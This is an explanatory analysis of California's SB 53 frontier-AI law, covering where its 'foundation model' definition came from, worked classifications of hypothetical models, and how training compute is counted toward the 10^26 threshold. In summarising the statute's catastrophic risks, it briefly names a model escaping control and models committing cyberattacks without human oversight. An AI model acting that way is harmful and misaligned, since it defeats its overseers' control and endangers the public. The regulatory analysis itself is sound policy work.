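# The "foundation model" definition in California's SB 53 and how it decides what counts as a frontier model

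## What the law says and where its wording came from

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a California law about the catastrophic risks of the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in January 2025, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). Its duties apply to "frontier models" and the companies that train them. A frontier model is a "foundation model" trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is an AI model that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks.

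Most of what the law requires is disclosure. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. It must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and it may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and summarise their risk assessments for the public and the state. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level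 help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. The civil penalty, which applies to the large developers, is at most $1 million per violation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

### The chain of definitions

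The enacted text, which the legislation archive AGORA reproduces as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), contains five definitions, each building on the one before. The first defines an AI model as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. This is broad enough to cover spam filters as well as chatbots. The wording closely follows the definition of an AI system that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2023.

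SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". It does not define "broad", "generality" or "wide range", so deciding whether a borderline model qualifies takes judgement.

A frontier model is a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and similar modifications. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and has used or intends to use that much computing power on it. Because intended use counts, a company can be a frontier developer on the first day of a training run, months before the total exceeds 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue of more than $500 million in the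 preceding calendar year.

A company below the revenue threshold is still a frontier developer if it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must produce the short transparency report and the incident reports, and is exempt only from the heavier duties. The California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups wrongly told the Assembly committee that the bill covered such models only if their developers had at least $500 million in revenue.

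Each definition builds on the one before it, so a frontier model must meet all of them. A weather model trained with 10^27 operations doesn't qualify unless it is also a foundation model, and a general chatbot trained with 10^24 operations doesn't qualify because it used too little compute. The law uses "foundation model" without the compute threshold in one place. A risk does not count as catastrophic if it comes from information that the public can already get in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore cannot use this exception by showing that a smaller chatbot gives the same answers as its own model.

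### What the law counts

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, that together turn an input into an output. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, the training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, compares the prediction with the real word, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the prediction better. It repeats this over trillions of words. Researchers call this method self-supervision because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label it. Each prediction and correction consists of multiplications and additions, and training compute is the total number of these operations performed during training. The total includes both floating-point operations, which work on numbers with a fractional part, and integer operations, which work on whole numbers.

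A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would take about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 operations, and ten thousand such chips running at full speed would take just under four months.

The figure of 10^26 operations is a total, not a rate, but the legislature's own papers describe it incorrectly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), gives the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", and the September analysis makes the same mistake about an earlier bill. The statute is therefore a more reliable source for the threshold than these summaries.

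Training continues after the first large run. In fine-tuning, developers adjust a trained model's weights using additional data, often a much smaller and more carefully chosen set. In reinforcement learning, a scoring rule rewards or penalises the model's outputs. For example, the model might attempt thousands of mathematics problems, and its weights would shift towards the reasoning that led to correct answers. Both methods are forms of post-training, and SB 53 names both in its rule for counting computing power.

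### Where the three conditions came from

The term "foundation model" comes from *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a paper that Rishi Bommasani and more than a hundred colleagues at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models published in August 2021. They wanted a name for a change in how people built AI. Developers were training one general model at great expense and adapting it to many jobs, instead of training a separate model for each. The paper defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, generally using self-supervision at scale, that people can adapt to many "downstream" tasks, meaning the particular uses that others build on top of it.

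The European Parliament turned this into legal language two years later. The European Commission had drafted the EU's AI Act around systems with an intended purpose, and models with no particular purpose fitted badly. Parliament's amendments of 14 June 2023 therefore added a definition of foundation models. It kept Stanford's conditions that a model be trained on broad data and be adaptable, and between them added that it be "designed for generality of output". That phrase was already in a compromise draft from April. An accompanying recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, described such models as built from algorithms meant to optimise for general and versatile output.

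Setting the phrases side by side shows how little California changed.

| SB 53 (2025) | Stanford (2021) | European Parliament (June 2023) | What California did |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trained on a broad data set" | "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" | "trained on broad data at scale" | Dropped "at scale"; "data" became "data set" |
| "designed for generality of output" | No counterpart | "designed for generality of output" | Kept it word for word |
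| "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | "can be adapted (e.g., fine-tuned) to a wide range of downstream tasks" | "can be adapted to a wide range of distinctive tasks" | Shortened the verb, kept the rest |

The only significant phrase California's definition omits is "at scale". In the Stanford paper those words describe the self-supervision, and in Parliament's version they describe the training data. Either way, they suggest that a foundation model is large. Without them, none of California's three conditions concerns size, and a modest general-purpose language model can meet all three. Only the 10^26 figure now separates large models from small ones, which is arguably tidier, since a number is easier to apply than "at scale".

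SB 53's wording is strong evidence that California copied the European text. Two drafters would be unlikely to come up with "designed for generality of output" separately. "Distinctive tasks" is even stronger evidence because it is slightly odd English. The usual word for tasks that differ from one another is "distinct", which the final EU law uses, but SB 53 says "distinctive", as the 2023 EU draft did.

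There is much less documentary evidence of where the wording came from. The Assembly committee's July analysis states that the bill "draws inspiration from SB 1047, EU AI Act, and the Working Group report", but that passage is about how flexible the law's scope should be. The analysis paraphrases the three conditions in the foundation model definition without crediting a source. The Working Group was a panel of experts that Newsom had convened on frontier AI, and the committee cites its report under the names of Bommasani and Singer. Bommasani, the lead author of the Stanford definition, therefore also had a leading part in the report that SB 53 set out to implement. This personal connection does not prove who chose the bill's wording. The phrase had also been public for two years by then, so the drafters could have taken it from an intermediate text without reading the European Parliament's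 amendments.

### The definitions California passed over

By 2025 the drafters had several other definitions to choose from. The most obvious was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order covered "dual-use foundation models", which had to be trained on broad data, generally use self-supervision, contain at least tens of billions of parameters, and be applicable across a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. SB 53's definition has no such danger requirement. A foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it is harmless, and its developer addresses danger afterwards, in the risk assessments.

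The EU moved away from Parliament's wording. The final AI Act, of 2024, does not use the term "foundation model". It defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, however its provider puts it on the market. The EU test depends on what the model can do, while SB 53's second condition depends on what the developer designed it for. The EU definition also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. SB 53 has no such exception, and its framework duty extends to models that a large developer uses only internally.

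Wiener's own earlier bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024, regulated "covered models". According to *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the June 2024 version defined a covered model as an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of over $100 million, or one made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That version did not require generality, so a large and expensive enough model built for a single narrow purpose would have qualified. Drafts from the spring of 2024 came a little closer to a generality condition, because they also covered any model that could be expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 on common benchmarks of general performance. But this test was meant to catch models that reached the same ability with less computing, and it did not exempt narrow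 models above the computing threshold.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, when "smaller, specialized models" might be just as dangerous. SB 53 does not address that objection. If anything, it covers fewer specialised models, because its three conditions exclude ones that SB 1047 would have covered.

The 10^26 figure comes from the executive order, in which Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to work out which models should be subject to federal reporting. Until the Secretary did so, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations", or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order did not explain why its drafters chose 10^26. They may have wanted to cover the next generation of models but not the current one, since Epoch AI estimates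 that training GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. SB 1047 adopted the figure and the phrase "integer or floating-point operations". SB 53 uses both but leaves out the biological threshold. The July analysis notes that SB 53's threshold matches SB 1047's and is ten times higher than the 10^25 at which the EU presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk.

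### How the definition changed within the bill

SB 53 began with the American definition and switched partway through to the European one, which has the three conditions. *California SB 53 March 2025 (CalCompute and Whistleblowers)* (2025), the text AGORA collected in early March, was a much smaller bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. It described a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data, uses self-supervision, and is "applicable across a wide range of contexts". That is the executive order's definition without the parameter count and the danger element.

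This early version defined a "developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model with at least $100 million worth of computing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) shows that this cost test was still in the text of 27 March. The three conditions were in place by 8 July. They could have been added by any of the amendments of 27 March, 23 May and 8 July listed in the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The July amendment seems the most likely, because that month Wiener rebuilt the bill around safety protocols and transparency reports and, as MultiState described in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), defined a "large developer" by 10^26 operations with no dollar threshold.

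The July bill used the same three conditions and the same number as the final law but combined them differently. It applied the threshold of 10^26 operations to the developer, so once a developer had trained, or begun to train, one foundation model above it, the duties extended to all of that developer's foundation models. A company that had crossed the threshold once and then released a small language model for phones, trained with 10^23 operations, would have owed a transparency report for the phone model too. The bill did let a developer leave some models out of its safety protocol on the ground that they posed no material catastrophic risk, but the developer had to describe how it excluded them.

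Over the summer legislators added a revenue threshold to the definition of a large developer. The committee proposed $100 million in July, and by 2 September the figure was $500 million. The California Legislature's summary of the 2 September text, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), still uses only the term "large developers", so the amendments of 5 September, about a week before the final votes, seem to have introduced the term "frontier model". Those amendments applied the 10^26 compute threshold to the model instead of the company and split developers into the law's current two tiers. The committee's September analysis lists the exclusion of foundation models below the compute threshold among several changes made to address opponents' concerns.

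This late change made the three conditions much less important. Under the July text, a company that had once passed 10^26 would have had to determine whether each new model, whatever its size, was a foundation model to know whether a report was due. Now that classification affects a developer's duties only when the model itself is above 10^26, and so far the companies using that much compute for training have mostly been building general-purpose models anyway. For foundation models below that threshold, the law only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents.

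## How to decide whether a model is a foundation model

A model must meet all three conditions, and each depends on a different kind of fact. The first concerns the data used to train the model, the second what the developer intended to make, and the third what others could adapt the finished model to do.

### The evidence for each condition

To show that a model was "trained on a broad data set", a regulator would want a record of where the training data came from, how much of it covers each subject and language, and whether it includes images, sound or code as well as prose. Outsiders can see some of this for models sold in Europe, because providers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training content, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The developer's intent and the model's abilities don't matter for this part of the definition. The definition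 doesn't say whether "broad" means a lot of data, many subjects or many kinds of data. A billion recordings of human heartbeats, for example, would be a lot of data about one subject. The September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection supports breadth of subject, since it describes foundation models as pre-trained on extensive datasets covering "a wide range of knowledge and skills". A court could treat that as evidence of what legislators meant, though it isn't bound by it.

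The condition "designed for generality of output" concerns the developer's intent. The evidence would be planning documents, the tasks the developer trained and tested the model on, its marketing and its terms of use. The transparency report that SB 53 requires also provides some evidence, because it must list the model's intended uses and the types of output it supports. But a developer that thinks its model falls outside the law won't publish one.

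The "generality of output" condition tests the developer's intent, so a developer could try to avoid it by calling a general model a coding assistant. That label shouldn't count for much if the developer trained the model on most of the web, tested it on law and medicine, and sold access to it for any purpose. A model that its developer really built for one job, but that turns out to be good at many, is harder to classify. Read literally, the condition excludes it. "Generality of output" is also ambiguous, because it could mean many types of output, such as text, images and sound, or many subjects within one type. The first reading would exclude a chatbot that only writes text, which can't be what the legislature wanted, so variety within a single type must be enough at least sometimes.

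Whether a model is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks" depends on its abilities, including ones that nobody has used yet. Useful evidence would be test results across many fields, results after fine-tuning, and a list of what customers have built. The statute doesn't say how many tasks make a wide range, how different they must be, or how much work it may take to adapt the model. There has to be some limit on that work, because a large neural network can learn a job quite unlike its first one with enough further training, and without a limit the condition would exclude almost nothing.

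Courts must construe SB 53 liberally to achieve its purposes. Its findings, in AGORA's copy of the text, include the aim of tracking risks from the "very most advanced" systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. In a close case, this favors treating a model above 10^26 operations as covered, but it gives much less guidance on a small model.

### Who could settle the open questions

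Miranda Bogen, who directs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, writes that the key phrases in all three conditions are "under-defined and will likely be contested". Her entry on SB 53 is in the group of entries on general-purpose AI (Lenhart, Adams et al.) in *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen et al., 2026), a handbook of legal definitions published by Aspen Digital.

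The first half of that claim is clearly right. The second half is less certain, because a dispute would arise only if a developer had trained a borderline model with more than 10^26 operations and had a reason to contest its classification. A company selling a general chatbot could not plausibly argue that its product is narrow.

Commentators have raised other problems of scope since the law passed. In *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (2025), Curl urged state officials to clarify "frontier model" before the term's meaning had to be litigated, but the difficulties Curl identified concern fine-tuning and distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), not breadth or generality. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., November 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, listed which companies the policy should cover as one of the design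 choices still facing California.

SB 53 gives no agency the power to define the three conditions by regulation. Only the Attorney General can sue for civil penalties, but an employee can sue a frontier developer for retaliating against a whistleblower. The whistleblower rules use the same definition, so a court might first interpret it in an employment dispute.

### The European Commission's test

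The EU's definition of a general-purpose AI model has the same problem as California's definition. The closest thing to an official worked interpretation is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which give a rule of thumb. The Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate either language (including speech and computer code) or images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers use roughly that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. It favoured language because a model can use language to communicate, store knowledge and reason.

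The rule has exceptions in both directions. A model that passes it but can do only a narrow set of tasks is not general-purpose, and a model that fails it but shows real generality is. Most of the Commission's examples are models too narrow to count even at 10^24 FLOP:

- transcribing speech, or reading text aloud
- sharpening or repairing images
- playing chess or video games
- modelling the weather or other physical systems
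- generating music or sound effects

Some of these, such as the chess and weather models, fail the rule because they don't produce the required type of output. The transcription model passes because it produces text, and is excluded only by the exception for narrow models. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI models have no legal force in California, and their threshold of 10^23 training operations would not help to apply SB 53. Any model that might be a frontier model has already used more than 10^26 operations, so only the guidelines' criterion for type of output and their list of exceptions could help decide whether it is a foundation model. The two laws can also give different answers. A model that its developer designed for one job but that proves to be general would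 count as a general-purpose model under EU law but, on a literal reading, would not be a foundation model under SB 53.

The EU definition requires a model to perform its tasks "competently", and Stan Adams of the Wikimedia Foundation criticises the Commission for not explaining that word. SB 53 avoids this difficulty because it requires only that a model be adaptable.

### Five models

Suppose that developers have trained each of the following models with more than 10^26 operations, so that only the three conditions are in doubt.

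| Model | Broad data set | Designed for generality of output | Adaptable to distinctive tasks | Foundation model under SB 53? | Passes the Commission's rule of thumb? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal chat model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code-only model | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable | Probably yes | Probably | Yes |
| Video generator | Yes | Arguable, probably yes | Arguable, probably yes | Probably | Yes |
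| Genome-sequence model | Arguable | Arguable, probably no | Arguable | Probably not | No |
| Driving model | Probably no | No | Probably no | No | No |

The chat model, which takes in and produces text, images and sound, is the case the definition was written for.

The code-only model was trained on public software in hundreds of programming languages. This is one kind of data, but it includes programs for banks, games and laboratories, along with comments and manuals in ordinary English. The model outputs only code, but code can make a computer do almost anything. The model can write programs, find bugs, translate code between programming languages and break into networks. Its ability to break into networks matters because the law is concerned with cyberattacks. Given that ability and the liberal construction clause, the better reading is that the law covers the model. A developer could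 still argue in good faith that a tool built only to write software is not "designed for generality".

The video generator easily meets the data requirement, because a large collection of captioned video covers nearly every subject. It is less clear whether one type of output can be general. European law suggests that it can. ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 99 Example of AI model with general-purpose* reproduces an explanatory paragraph of the AI Act that includes video among the outputs of large generative models, which "can readily accommodate a wide range of distinctive tasks". (The recitals kept the word "distinctive" after the AI Act's definition changed to "distinct".) A California court need not follow the recital, but that phrase is nearly the same as SB 53's. The same generator might make advertisements, animate diagrams and simulate streets for training robots. Someone who regards all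 of that as the single task of making video would conclude that its output isn't general.

The genome model is the hardest to classify. Its developer trained it on DNA from bacteria, plants and animals, so the data spans many forms of life but contains only DNA. The model can predict whether a mutation causes disease, classify unknown organisms and design new genes. A judge might treat these all as genetics, though a biologist would consider them very different tasks. The design condition seems most likely to exclude the model, because every output is a sequence or a score for one. However, researchers often call such systems "genomic foundation models", and a developer that used the phrase in its advertising would give the Attorney General an argument that the definition applies.

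The driving model was trained on road recordings and produces steering and braking commands. Engineers might adapt it to lorries or delivery robots, but it would still only drive. If the developer started from a general model that processes images and text, the finished driving model would still fail the design condition, but the general model would remain a foundation model, and any duties attached to it would continue.

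### Whether dangerous specialised models escape

The Assembly committee's analysis of SB 53 describes an AI system for discovering drugs that researchers altered in 2022 to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it generated 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents, some of them potentially deadlier than any known agent. These were computer designs, and someone would still have had to make the chemicals. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert help with chemical weapons, but the law would not have covered this system.

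The small, specialised models that Newsom's veto message warned about fall outside SB 53 because they do not meet the three conditions for a foundation model and are also too small to be frontier models. The drug system was far too small, so SB 53 would not have covered it even without the three conditions.

Many biological models are also exempt from SB 53 because they use too little training compute, so nobody needs to decide whether they are general. Executive Order 14110 set a separate reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological-sequence models, evidently on the view that such a model could be worrying at a small fraction of a chatbot's training compute. A genome model trained with 10^24 operations would have had to be reported under the order but is exempt under SB 53.

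The generality conditions therefore change the result only for specialised models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would matter much more if California adopted the order's lower threshold for biology but still applied it only to foundation models, because genome models might then fail the design condition and not be covered. The order avoided this problem by applying its 10^23 threshold according to the type of training data, whether or not the model was general.

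There is a decent case for the conditions because they exclude harmless specialised models. Without them, a company that trained an enormous weather model would have to publish reports about it, even though the model has no obvious way to help anyone build a weapon or to escape control. But the conditions also exclude dangerous specialised models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that foundation models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. That finding doesn't address specialised models.

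Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) argue instead that generality and adaptability make general-purpose AI "a poor regulatory target". Existing rules assume that a system has a defined task, but a general model can be used for many. This argument is stronger against laws on hiring or lending than against SB 53, which concerns a short list of extreme harms and doesn't require anyone to predict every use.

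### Where the term matters apart from the frontier line

SB 53 uses "foundation model" without the compute threshold in a few places, and the three conditions matter more there. Among these places, they matter least in the voluntary reporting of incidents with smaller foundation models, because a developer loses nothing by misclassifying a model.

Whether a model is a foundation model also matters for the rule that excludes publicly accessible information from catastrophic risk. The public source can't be a foundation model, which rules out a smaller chatbot, but other kinds of model are less clear. Suppose a frontier model explains a step in making a toxin, and the only other source is a public genome model. The exclusion applies only if the genome model is not a foundation model. A broader reading of the term therefore leaves developers fewer sources to point to. The statute is also unclear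 about public web pages written by a chatbot, since either the page or the chatbot could be called the source.

The whistleblower rules are the most important of these provisions. They protect frontier developers' employees who are responsible for managing safety risks, and they define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models, not frontier models. An employee who reports a specific and substantial danger from the company's 10^24-operation chatbot is protected, even though the company owes no transparency report for that chatbot. If the danger comes from a specialised biology model of the same size, this protection depends on whether the model meets the three conditions. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that the danger exists, which should help when the classification is debatable, and California's general whistleblower law still applies.

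### Whether routers, filters and tools are part of the model

Besides its model weights, a chatbot may include filters that block dangerous requests, tools for searching the web, and a router that sends easy questions to a cheaper model. Bogen doubts that SB 53's definitions cover these other parts.

SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system", wording that follows the OECD's definition of an AI *system*. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and policy documents and found the boundary between the two terms very unclear. It proposes that a model is the trained parameters plus the architecture needed to run them, and that a system is one or more models plus an interface and whatever else connects them to the world. By that standard, SB 53's definition of a model describes a system.

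However, the rest of the statute suggests that other software is not part of the model. It describes a foundation model as "trained", and nobody trains a search tool in that sense. It also defines deployment to include giving others a model for "combination with other software", and its definition of catastrophic risk has a separate rule for harm that a model causes together with other software. Neither provision would make much sense if the model already included the other software. The narrower reading, close to the one Sun and colleagues propose, therefore seems better.

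On that reading, web search, stored instructions and hand-written filters are outside the model, while small trained add-ons that adjust its weights are part of it. A filter that is a trained network is harder to place, and Sun and colleagues would include it only in some cases. Whether a router is part of the model depends on what it routes between. Some large models contain many specialised sub-networks, called experts, and a built-in router that picks a few of them for each piece of text. The experts and router can't work alone, so together they are one model. A router that chooses between two separately trained chatbots is ordinary product software, and each chatbot has to be classified on its own.

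The wider reading, which treats the whole product as the "model", could sometimes weaken regulation. For example, a company could filter a general chatbot so that it answered only cooking questions, then argue that it had designed the product for a narrow purpose. On the narrower reading, the filter makes no difference because the general model inside still meets all three conditions.

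## How to count the computing power

Once a model meets the three conditions, the remaining step is to add up the computing power used to train it, but the statute leaves some doubt about what to include. Under the counting clause, in AGORA's copy of the law, the total "shall include" the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model.

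A model's total includes the operations used to train it and any earlier models it was built from, but not those used to train other versions. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 9.5 × 10^25 operations, then makes a coding version and a medical version from it, using another 3 × 10^24 on each. Each version totals 9.8 × 10^25, which is below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer instead gives the medical training to the coding version, that model reaches 1.01 × 10^26 and is a frontier model.

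Experiments and abandoned runs don't seem to count, because they aren't part of "the original training run". They are a large share of what a laboratory spends. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks computing in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. It puts the cost of training GPT-4.5 in the hundreds of millions.

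### Estimating the first run

A developer can get its total from its own records, by multiplying the number of chips, the length of the run and the speed the chips actually reached. Outsiders rarely have those records, so they usually estimate the first run with a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to correct the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six operations per parameter per token.

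For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only a few of its specialised sub-networks for each token, the calculation should count only the active parameters. Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) lists that model, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active, and 15.5 trillion training tokens. The formula gives 3 × 10^24 operations. Counting all trillion parameters would give 9.3 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model almost at California's threshold. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, gives a matching estimate of about 3 × 10^24 for the earlier Kimi K2.

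For a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 9.6 × 10^25 operations, 4% below the 10^26 threshold. If the developer then uses 5 × 10^24 operations for reinforcement learning, the total rises to 1.01 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model.

That result depends on how one counts the reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, generating an answer takes about two operations per parameter per token and adjusting the weights afterwards takes about six, so generating answers used a quarter of the 5 × 10^24 operations. Without that quarter, the total is 9.975 × 10^25, just under the threshold. The better reading includes it, because the statute counts "computing for" reinforcement learning and the model has to generate answers before it can learn from them.

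The formula also leaves out some of the computation that relates distant parts of a long document to one another. It fits image and video generators poorly, since many of them don't learn by predicting tokens. It also misses the extra operations that occur when developers save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again, which can raise the total by up to a third. The chips do perform those operations, so a literal reading of SB 53 would count them, and the example model would then pass 10^26 before any reinforcement learning. A 4% margin means very little with errors this large, so a developer that close to the threshold should check its records or assume that the law applies.

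### Whether SB 53 was the first to count post-training

Bogen, in her entry in Lenhart and colleagues, writes that SB 53 differs from similar definitions by including post-training in its threshold. That is overstated, because SB 1047 already had its separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model. The version that passed, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), added that the fine-tuning must cost more than $10 million. Whoever did that much fine-tuning became a "developer" with duties of their own. Below that level, the bill meant to treat the result as a derivative of the original. (The drafting was clumsy. Read literally, a fine-tuned copy that cost less than $10 million was neither a covered model nor a derivative.)

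Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 adds together the computing power used in each stage. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tunes it with 3 × 10^25, the total is above SB 53's threshold. SB 1047's fine-tuning rule would not have applied, because the starting model was not a covered model.

Even adding the stages was not entirely new. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written jointly with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, describes simply adding pre-training and post-training compute as the standard method and the one Biden's executive order used. Unlike the order, SB 53 spells out this method in its text. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, uses the same cumulative count, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

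### Whose computing counts

Many companies download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters its developer has published, and fine-tune it instead of training a model from scratch. SB 53 leaves open whether the computing used to train the downloaded model counts towards the new company's total, a question SB 1047 also answered clearly. Curl finds problems both with counting it and with leaving it out.

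If the computing used to train an open model counts toward the total for a company that fine-tunes it, the law could cover companies that nobody had in mind. Curl's example is Airbnb, which relies heavily on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models. If Airbnb fine-tuned one for customer service, it might technically become a frontier developer and might not know it, because Alibaba did not disclose how much computing it used to train Qwen. If the earlier computing doesn't count, companies such as Cursor, Harvey and Character.AI could build products close to the frontier on open models and have no duties under the law.

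Curl's first worry is based on the definition of a frontier *model*, but the duties fall on a frontier *developer*. That definition covers only a person who "has used, or intends to use" more than the threshold amount of computing power to train the model. On the natural reading, Airbnb has used only the computing power that its own fine-tuning took. The words "has used" would also be redundant if training a frontier model were enough by itself.

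The reading that counts only a company's own computing seems better, though a cautious lawyer wouldn't rely on it. Saying that Airbnb used computing power that Alibaba paid for strains the word "used", and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening companies behind the frontier. But the definition refers back to the "technical specifications" of a frontier model, which include the rule that the original run counts, so one could argue that a company "uses" that run when it builds on the result. The extra words might be there only to cover a developer whose run has not yet passed 10^26 operations, and courts must read the law liberally. JD Supra's *California SB 53 — Expanded Compliance Guide for Frontier AI Developers* tells companies to estimate cumulative computing for every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified.

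Suppose a laboratory publishes a model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, and a hotel chain fine-tunes it with 10^23. If only the chain's own computing counts, it has used a thousandth of the threshold and has no obligations. If the laboratory's computing counts too, the chain is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report and, if its revenue is high enough, a frontier AI framework. The framework would be an odd requirement for the chain, which had no part in the training that produced any dangerous abilities.

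The own-computing reading can also leave a frontier model without a frontier developer. In the earlier example, one company trained a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25. The finished model is a frontier model, but neither company has used 10^26 operations, so neither is a frontier developer and no one has to file a report. A corporate group might try to do this deliberately by giving the first training run to one subsidiary and the post-training to another. SB 53 adds affiliates' revenues together to identify large developers but has no matching rule for their computing. A court would probably reject such an obvious attempt to avoid the law.

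A real case from 2026 resembles the one Curl feared. Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, built its Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Digital Applied reports that in March, Cursor's Lee Robinson disclosed that computing was split one quarter to three quarters between the base model and further training. Moonshot's part was presumably the quarter. If that part was about 3 × 10^24 operations, Composer 2 took about 1.2 × 10^25 in total, roughly an eighth of the threshold.

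| Case | Base model | Company's own training | Frontier developer if only its own computing counts? | Frontier developer if all of it counts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel chain | 1.5 × 10^26 | 10^23 | No | Yes |
| Second company in a chain | 8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| Cursor, Composer 2 (estimate) | 3 × 10^24 | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |

So Composer 2 is probably not a frontier model, whichever reading is right. Even if the estimate for the base model is several times too low, the total stays under the threshold. Composer 2.5 came later and may have used more computing power.

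The same arithmetic weakens the Airbnb example. Epoch AI puts one older model, Qwen-2.5 72B, at 7.9 × 10^24 operations, so Airbnb would have to add more than ten times that amount to pass 10^26. The dispute only matters when training the base model already took a large fraction of 10^26 operations. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25, was the largest model with published weights in Epoch's list of the largest models from about mid-2025. Newer open models may well have come closer to 10^26.

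No official guidance settles whose computing counts. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the web page where it collected comments until June 2026, only repeats the statutory definitions. Curl would count all the computing but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business. The department can only recommend such a change to the legislature, though Curl writes that it can make the change itself.

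### What the total leaves out

The other difficulty Curl raises is distillation, in which a student model is trained on the outputs of a stronger teacher model. A full count would include the computing power used to train the teacher, run it to produce the outputs, and train the student. SB 53 seems to count only the last, because the student is a new model with its own original training run rather than a modified version of the teacher.

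Distillation can save a lot of computing. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the computing used to train the teacher. Curl is partly right that a developer could bypass SB 53 by training a large teacher and distilling it into a student below the line. The teacher is still a frontier model and its developer is still a frontier developer. If the developer is a large one, its framework must cover the teacher even if the teacher is never released. But the developer avoids a transparency report for the student, which may be the only model that the public ever uses. A company that distils somebody else's model may have no duties under SB 53 at all.

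Unlike SB 53, the version of New York's RAISE Act in the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) had a clause extending it to smaller models derived from large ones.

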